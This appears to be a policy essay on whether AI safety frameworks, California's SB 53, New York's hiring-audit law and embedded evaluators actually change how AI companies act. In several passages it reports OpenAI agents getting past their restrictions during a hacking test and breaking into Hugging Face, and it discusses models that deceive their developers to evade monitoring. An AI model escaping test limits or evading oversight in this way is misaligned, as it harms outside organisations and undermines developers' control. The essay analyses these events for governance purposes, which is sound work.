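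These scores measure disclosure at least as much as behaviour. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would get no points for that protection. Another indicator covers whether a company advances AI safety research, which several companies were doing long before they made any commitments to the White House.

### New York's hiring law

The best data on a written AI requirement comes from New York City's Local Law 144, a hiring law unrelated to catastrophic risk. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also post the results and notify applicants.

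About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent), according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

The 95 percent may include employers that weren't breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision. One employer might rank applicants by a tool's score alone, while another using identical software gives the score no more weight than an interview. Only the first needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool. *Null Compliance* is named for the result that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

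The audits that employers did post looked good. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 0.7. American employers usually try to stay above 0.8, a rule of thumb from discrimination law, and nearly all the posted audits did. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason not to post them. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on the same study, notes that a company's lawyers may consider posting an audit riskier than not posting one. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

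The city did little to find out which employers were covered. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City officials had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The officials hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include asking some employers to demonstrate their tools.

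The law changed some decisions about deployment. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. It's unclear whether this helped applicants, because employers who give up the software go back to human screeners, who may be just as biased and don't have to be audited.

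### Safeguards that start at a threshold

Under most safety frameworks, the developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, and if the model reaches a set threshold, the developer must have particular safeguards in place before releasing it.

Anthropic used this mechanism when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had reached this threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it switched on stricter protections, including filters that block help with such weapons. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards the next month as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. In its first notice about Astra, OpenAI credits its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, with guiding that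 work.

Both companies would probably have built something similar without the frameworks, because they had reputations to protect and many of their staff had worried about biological weapons for years. The frameworks more plausibly affected the timing. If no rule ties a filter to a release, managers can easily release the model now and add the filter in the next version. But neither company has published the internal discussions that would show whether anyone wanted to do this.

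Anthropic met one demanding requirement for the release of Opus 4 but loosened another. About a week before the release, it relaxed its framework's security standard to exclude theft of model weights by employees with advanced access to the systems that handle them.

Frameworks have also affected testing, and not always safely. A rule that requires thorough tests of dangerous abilities encourages testers to switch off a model's filters, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. Such a rule can create a hazard unless it includes equally strict requirements for where the tests take place.

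### Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a safety framework affecting a major release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber abilities. It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

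After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 1, OpenAI said it would restrict access to the strongest cyber tools and release a more limited version to everyone else.

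OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, even if the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might only have to review a flagged action, but a task running through a customer's own software would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company that only wanted to look careful would probably not risk interrupting paying customers.

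OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though. It had disclosed the Hugging Face breach less than three weeks before the August announcement, and politicians were asking questions. In June, Anthropic had lost two models to a government order. OpenAI might have held Astra back under that much scrutiny even without a framework.

The pause in internal work is harder to explain as public relations, because customers couldn't see it. When METR quoted OpenAI's framework in December 2025, it already required safeguards for Critical models during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Most likely, the framework determined which work stopped, and the breach made OpenAI apply it strictly.

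The delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough. AISI, an outside evaluator, tested Astra and a later version on a simulated company network and reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

The framework's threshold worked for Astra, but it was too high to cover a different unreleased model that had already carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The framework requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical, and Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that rating. The earlier model had therefore broken into a real company while rated below the threshold.

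### Disputed wording and rewritten frameworks

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

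OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, adds that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The requirement therefore depended on a capability that OpenAI defined and could only estimate.

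The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The framework apparently didn't change this release, since OpenAI went ahead without the safeguards. But without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no text to hold OpenAI to, and without SB 53, OpenAI would have faced no risk of a fine in the dispute. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests the safeguards were worth arguing about, though it doesn't show that the Midas Project was right about Codex.

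Developers can also rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic once committed in its framework to pausing training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with a model's abilities. In February 2026, it adopted a version that made any delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There is a serious argument for these changes, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But they also weaken the commitments most when competition is intense. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies twice a year, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back safety commitments.

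OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August, while it was applying the old one to Astra (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). A revision was to be expected after the breach, and a framework from 2023 would be a poor guide to the models of 2026, so revising it isn't by itself evidence of bad faith. But if the old rule would have forbidden something the company did after the revision, then the company changed the rule instead of its plans.

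SB 53 allows a large developer to change its safety framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but sets no particular standards for doing so. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the Hugging Face breach was an obvious test of that requirement.

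The breach fell outside it. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The law lists four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth has three conditions:

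- The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The breach may have met the first two conditions. OpenAI's agents got past its restrictions, and the test was supposed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is doubtful because the damage was far from catastrophic. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge these conditions properly without investigating, although reports are meant to give the state information to investigate. New York and Illinois copied the definition into their laws.

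The public might not have learned much from a mandatory report. Such a report must include the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, and it is exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). OpenAI's voluntary account was far more detailed.

Another part of SB 53 may prove more useful. According to the law firm O'Melveny, it requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so these assessments were the state's best chance of an early warning. It would be useful to know whether any assessment OpenAI sent before July mentioned agents escaping from a test.

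Officials have relied on other laws to investigate the breach, using general powers that the states had before anyone wrote a safety framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. In 2025, as part of the company's corporate restructuring, he had signed a binding agreement with it that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, adds that he is watching whether the AI industry complies with consumer protection, data security and several other kinds of law. Steve Marshall, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

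Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law protects as whistleblowers.

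In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* contrasts this request with the company's earlier opposition. The request may be sincere, but after its recent embarrassing incident, OpenAI also benefits if its competitors face the same rules.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is the most detailed defence of SB 53's approach. Scott Singer and his colleagues describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims, though so far the state has done much less checking than trusting. Singer and his colleagues think California still has to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure it receives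 enough information about serious incidents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly saw what a company chose to show them about one model or incident. Mission Local reports that even the investigators OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face breach agreed not to examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were. They therefore couldn't determine whether OpenAI's staff had followed its procedures, which is the most important question about written requirements.

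Two arrangements from the fall of 2026 go further. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

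An evaluator inside a company can check things that nobody could learn from a framework, such as whether the tests finished before managers set the release date. But limits on publishing could still matter. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model's safeguards are easy to bypass. Readers still learn this if the company redacts the method, but a report published two months late can't affect the release, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

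Both companies also chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. The "soft pressure" on auditors that METR's Rif Saurous described can come from the need for access as well as from money. METR now has access to both companies, and would lose much of what it can see if it fell out with either one. It also originally proposed safety frameworks, which might make it slower to conclude that they don't work.

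The pool of experts is small. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives incident reports. The state needs people who understand these companies, but an evaluator may find it awkward to criticise a likely future employer.

Employees who write the safety documents can see even more than an embedded evaluator. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that outsiders use to judge OpenAI's releases, had resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. His resignation doesn't establish that any particular report was wrong, but few people were better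 placed to know how much the reports influenced decisions. His criticism should make readers more cautious about treating a thorough report as evidence of a careful release.

### Foundations or false assurance

The best argument for written requirements is that later rules can build on them, even if the current ones don't work well. Companies voluntarily wrote capability thresholds into their frameworks, and SB 53 then required large developers to describe their thresholds and comply with what they had written. Brookings calls this an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and auditors will need written standards to check them against. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start because AI changes faster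 than detailed rules can.

Written requirements can also help employees who think that work on a dangerous model should stop, because they can cite a rule the company has already published. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until stronger security controls were in place. The framework would have made it easier for someone inside the company to win the argument for that pause.

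Critics can answer that the company writes the rule, decides whether it applies, judges its own compliance and can change the wording afterwards, so the rule will mostly reflect what the company was willing to do anyway. None of the releases described here clearly contradicts this. Anthropic had its own reasons to add filters to Opus 4. OpenAI released Codex despite the dispute, and limited Astra when caution was also good for its reputation.

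The more serious criticism is that these documents make people feel safer than they are. When Mission Local asked Governor Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047, the stricter bill that included a shutdown requirement, a spokesperson answered that he had since signed SB 53. But the breach that prompted the question hadn't triggered SB 53's reporting requirement. Officials who believe a law already covers a problem are less likely to pass a better one. However, the breach also led OpenAI and several legislators to call for stronger rules, so the false assurance didn't last long in this case.

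There is evidence that written requirements create records and some legal risk for companies, but much less that they change releases. The most convincing case would be a company that wanted to release a model, had no scandal to worry about, and held it back because of a written rule. Embedded evaluators could look for such a case by recording the planned date, intended users and expected safeguards a month before each release, and later publishing what changed after the tests and why. If nothing changed over a dozen releases, the written rules would probably just be describing what the company already planned to do.
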